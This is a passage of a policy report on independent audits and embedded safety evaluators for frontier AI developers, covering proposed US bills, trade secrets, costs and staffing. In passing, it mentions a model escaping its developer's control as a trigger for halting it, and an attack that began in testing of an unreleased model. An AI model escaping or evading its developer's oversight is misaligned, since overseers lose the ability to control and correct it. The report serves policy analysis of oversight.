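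Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much a reader can rely on them. At the lowest of four levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judged that the industry had reached only the lowest level by January 2026. They recommend that the leading developers move to the second level soon, and they think nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two. A clean audit in the near future would therefore not rule out that the company had misled its auditors.

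Some of the public rules already exist. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside assessors, and to hire an auditor each year to check that they have complied with the law. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models in-house. Leicht reports that California has also adopted a version of independent verification, in which approved private organisations check developers' work.

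These laws create demand for auditors, but auditors check only what the rules require. If a rule requires a company to publish a plan, for example, an auditor can confirm that it did so without assessing whether the plan is good. Annual audits also leave long gaps without outside oversight.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would set a more ambitious standard, "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Its requirements would vary with developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The government would license competing organisations to verify that developers met the standard, and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, praised the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, not only when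 a catastrophe is imminent.

Competition between verifiers may improve their methods, but it may also reward leniency if the developer chooses the verifier. The threat of losing a licence is a weak deterrent when accidents are rare. Suppose a lenient verifier has two clients, each with a 5% chance of a serious accident every year. There is about a 60% chance that neither will have one in five years, which would leave the government with no obvious reason to act. Brundage and colleagues propose a better remedy, an "auditor of auditors" that would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If it regularly repeated a sample of audits, it could detect poor work before an accident happened.

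Anthropic has drafted its own bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. They would have to report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours, a deadline that addresses the slow escalation in the GovAI proposal. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

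But the judge could do so only if there was a foreseeable risk that the model would soon cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No recently disclosed incident has caused harm on that scale. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could suspend a model, and it would have to go to a judge, so Anthropic would get some protection against another order like the one in June. The evaluators could quickly report an extreme danger, but the court procedure would not help them get ordinary recommendations adopted.

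### Why a developer might refuse

Trade secrets are an obvious reason to keep specialists out. An evaluator with wide access learns how the company trains its models and could take that knowledge to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the company supply the evaluators' computers, log what they open and screen any notes they take away. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival, like the one-year restriction on senior bank examiners. They argue that evaluators under strict terms could pose less risk than the developer's own staff, who may be free to move to a competitor immediately.

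These measures should work well for files but less well for what evaluators remember, such as how engineers solve a particular problem. A waiting period helps with that because knowledge about AI goes out of date quickly. It doesn't cover an organisation that works inside one developer and then inside a rival a few months later, as METR did at Anthropic and OpenAI, but such an organisation could assign a separate team to each company if it had enough people. A developer could also use security as an excuse for restrictions that mainly prevent embarrassment. Requiring developers to give reasons for each refusal, and letting evaluators publish the refusals, would make that harder.

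Developers also worry that a court might force them to disclose an evaluator's findings, as happened to Capital One. The proposed remedy is a contract requiring the evaluator to tell the developer about any legal demand and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. This gives trade secrets some protection, but a contract can't override a court order, so a company's lawyers would still have reason to fear a document proving that managers knew about a flaw.

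That fear makes a developer less willing to admit an evaluator, but it also gives the developer more reason to act on a report once one exists, because a court is likely to judge a company more harshly for ignoring a written warning. Congress could make evaluators' reports inadmissible, but then people harmed by AI would lose evidence and the developer would pay for less of the harm it caused. A narrower rule might keep a report out of court for a few months while the developer fixed the problems in it, which would reward prompt repairs without hiding the evidence permanently.

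Staff time is a weaker objection. Someone has to vet the evaluators, set up their accounts and answer their questions. If each of 20 evaluators takes up a fifth of an employee's time, the developer loses the equivalent of four full-time employees. That is a small loss for a company that plans to invest hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evaluation, as Anthropic does. The burden is greater if the evaluators all need the same few engineers. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard contracts and a liaison who coordinates the visit. Standard contracts should save time at little risk, but a liaison can become a gatekeeper, and OpenAI's dismissal of its main contact with METR may make the job unattractive.

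The hardest problem is that developers who volunteer for evaluation may lose business by publishing the findings. Suppose an evaluation costs a company $5 million in staff time and prevents incidents that would have cost it $10 million. If the published findings also drive $8 million of business to rivals who published nothing, the company loses $3 million overall. Customers have less reason to switch if every developer has to publish similar findings. If the company lost no business, it would gain $5 million from the same evaluation.

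Charnock and colleagues mention an exit clause, which would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. The clause would probably lead more developers to volunteer, but the public would miss the findings it most needed. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a company can improve its reputation by accepting scrutiny and responding well to it. Customers would have to notice the difference, however. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of government contracts. This would not affect developers that can do without the contracts.

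A law that covers every frontier developer is the best remedy for this problem. The companies seem to agree, at least in principle. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive has endorsed compulsory outside reviews, and Anthropic's draft bill would require them too. Both companies have already let evaluators in voluntarily, so they have an interest in making their rivals do the same. They may also hope that supporting a moderate law will help them avoid a stricter one.

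### How many specialists, and who would train them

If each of five developers got a team as large as those the Federal Reserve assigned to the biggest banks, a full programme would need 75 to 100 specialists. If each specialist cost $300,000 a year, the programme would cost $22.5 million to $30 million a year, or one and a half to two times CAISI's 2026 budget. An annual fee of $4.5 million to $6 million per developer would cover it.

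The cost could easily be higher. Specialists who must wait a year before joining an AI company will want compensation. If they work for two years and earn nothing in the third, they need $450,000 a year to average $300,000, which raises the total to between $33.75 million and $45 million. They also need to use the models, which adds to the cost. OpenAI gave the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack about $400,000 of free usage. If each of the five teams used that much every month, it would add $24 million a year. Evaluators can accept free usage, but then they rely on the developer for access they need to do their work.

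Even so, staffing is a bigger obstacle than funding. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI, and this programme would need at least 12 times as many. If 30% left each year, it would also have to recruit and train 23 to 30 replacements annually. Good candidates need to know how developers train and monitor models, how to attack those systems, and how to investigate an organisation. Most people with the technical skills probably already work for the developers.

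There doesn't seem to be any public plan to train safety specialists at government expense and place them in AI companies. The gap is conspicuous because public training was central to several older programmes. CDC trained infection-control nurses for hospitals, and the NRC trains its own resident inspectors.

Existing proposals cover parts of the job of training specialists and placing them inside developers. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors by grade and speciality, which would certify their skills but not train them. The federally funded research centres Leicht proposes could both train and employ evaluators. A larger CAISI could take on recruits, have them test models for a year or two, and then send them to work inside developers, but this would require a much bigger budget and more stable leadership than CAISI has had so far.

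The government could also create a reserve corps, whose members would keep their ordinary jobs and work for the government for a few weeks a year or after an incident. Like the wartime safety men, they would bring current knowledge from another workplace. But many of the best candidates would work for rival AI developers, a much more serious conflict of interest than sending a can manufacturer's safety expert to a shell factory. A corps drawn from universities, nonprofits and security firms would avoid the worst conflicts, although its members would know less about how frontier developers work.

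### What Congress and the White House are considering

By the start of December 2026, members of Congress had several competing proposals. Some are not yet bills.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require developers to submit to review by licensed private verifiers | With a House committee since July, and under revision |
| American AI Security Act | Have the NSA review powerful models before release | Introduced on 10 November and sent to two House committees |
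| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown | With a House committee since July |
| National AI Charter Act | Require AI companies to get a federal charter, much as national banks do | A published framework, not yet a bill |
| Anthropic's draft | Require reviews by registered evaluators | A private draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress |

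Three House members also announced a bipartisan outline for AI safety legislation on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the auditing model, but its sponsors have to decide how far it should override state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would affect laws in Illinois, California and New York. One sponsor, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws.

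In September, the other main sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, said the bill might get a hearing in November and go into a package for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He had not signed on to Trahan's changes by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without him. Her version would also add audits of companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

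The American AI Security Act would give specialists' advice the most force. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, unless the agency missed its 30-day deadline, which it could extend by another 30 days. But the review happens before release, so it could miss dangers from a model used only in-house. The AI Kill Switch Act seems to have a similar gap, because it covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model and which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's sponsors introduced it. A specialist inside the company could have seen the risky tests while they were running.

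Under the charter proposal, each company would have an independent chief safety officer who reported to the board, and the board would include a technical safety specialist, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The officer would resemble a defence contractor's facility security officer, but with better access to the board. Charter fees would pay for a new federal authority, so the programme would not have to compete with CAISI for money.

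All these bills will expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That should make hearings and new bills more likely, but even if every Democrat voted to override a presidential veto, they would still need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. President Trump has so far preferred voluntary agreements, so a compulsory placement programme would probably need his support or a serious incident that changed many Republicans' minds.

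In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Trump said it would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force doesn't appear to have published a report by early December, so it is unclear whether it will recommend placing specialists in AI companies.
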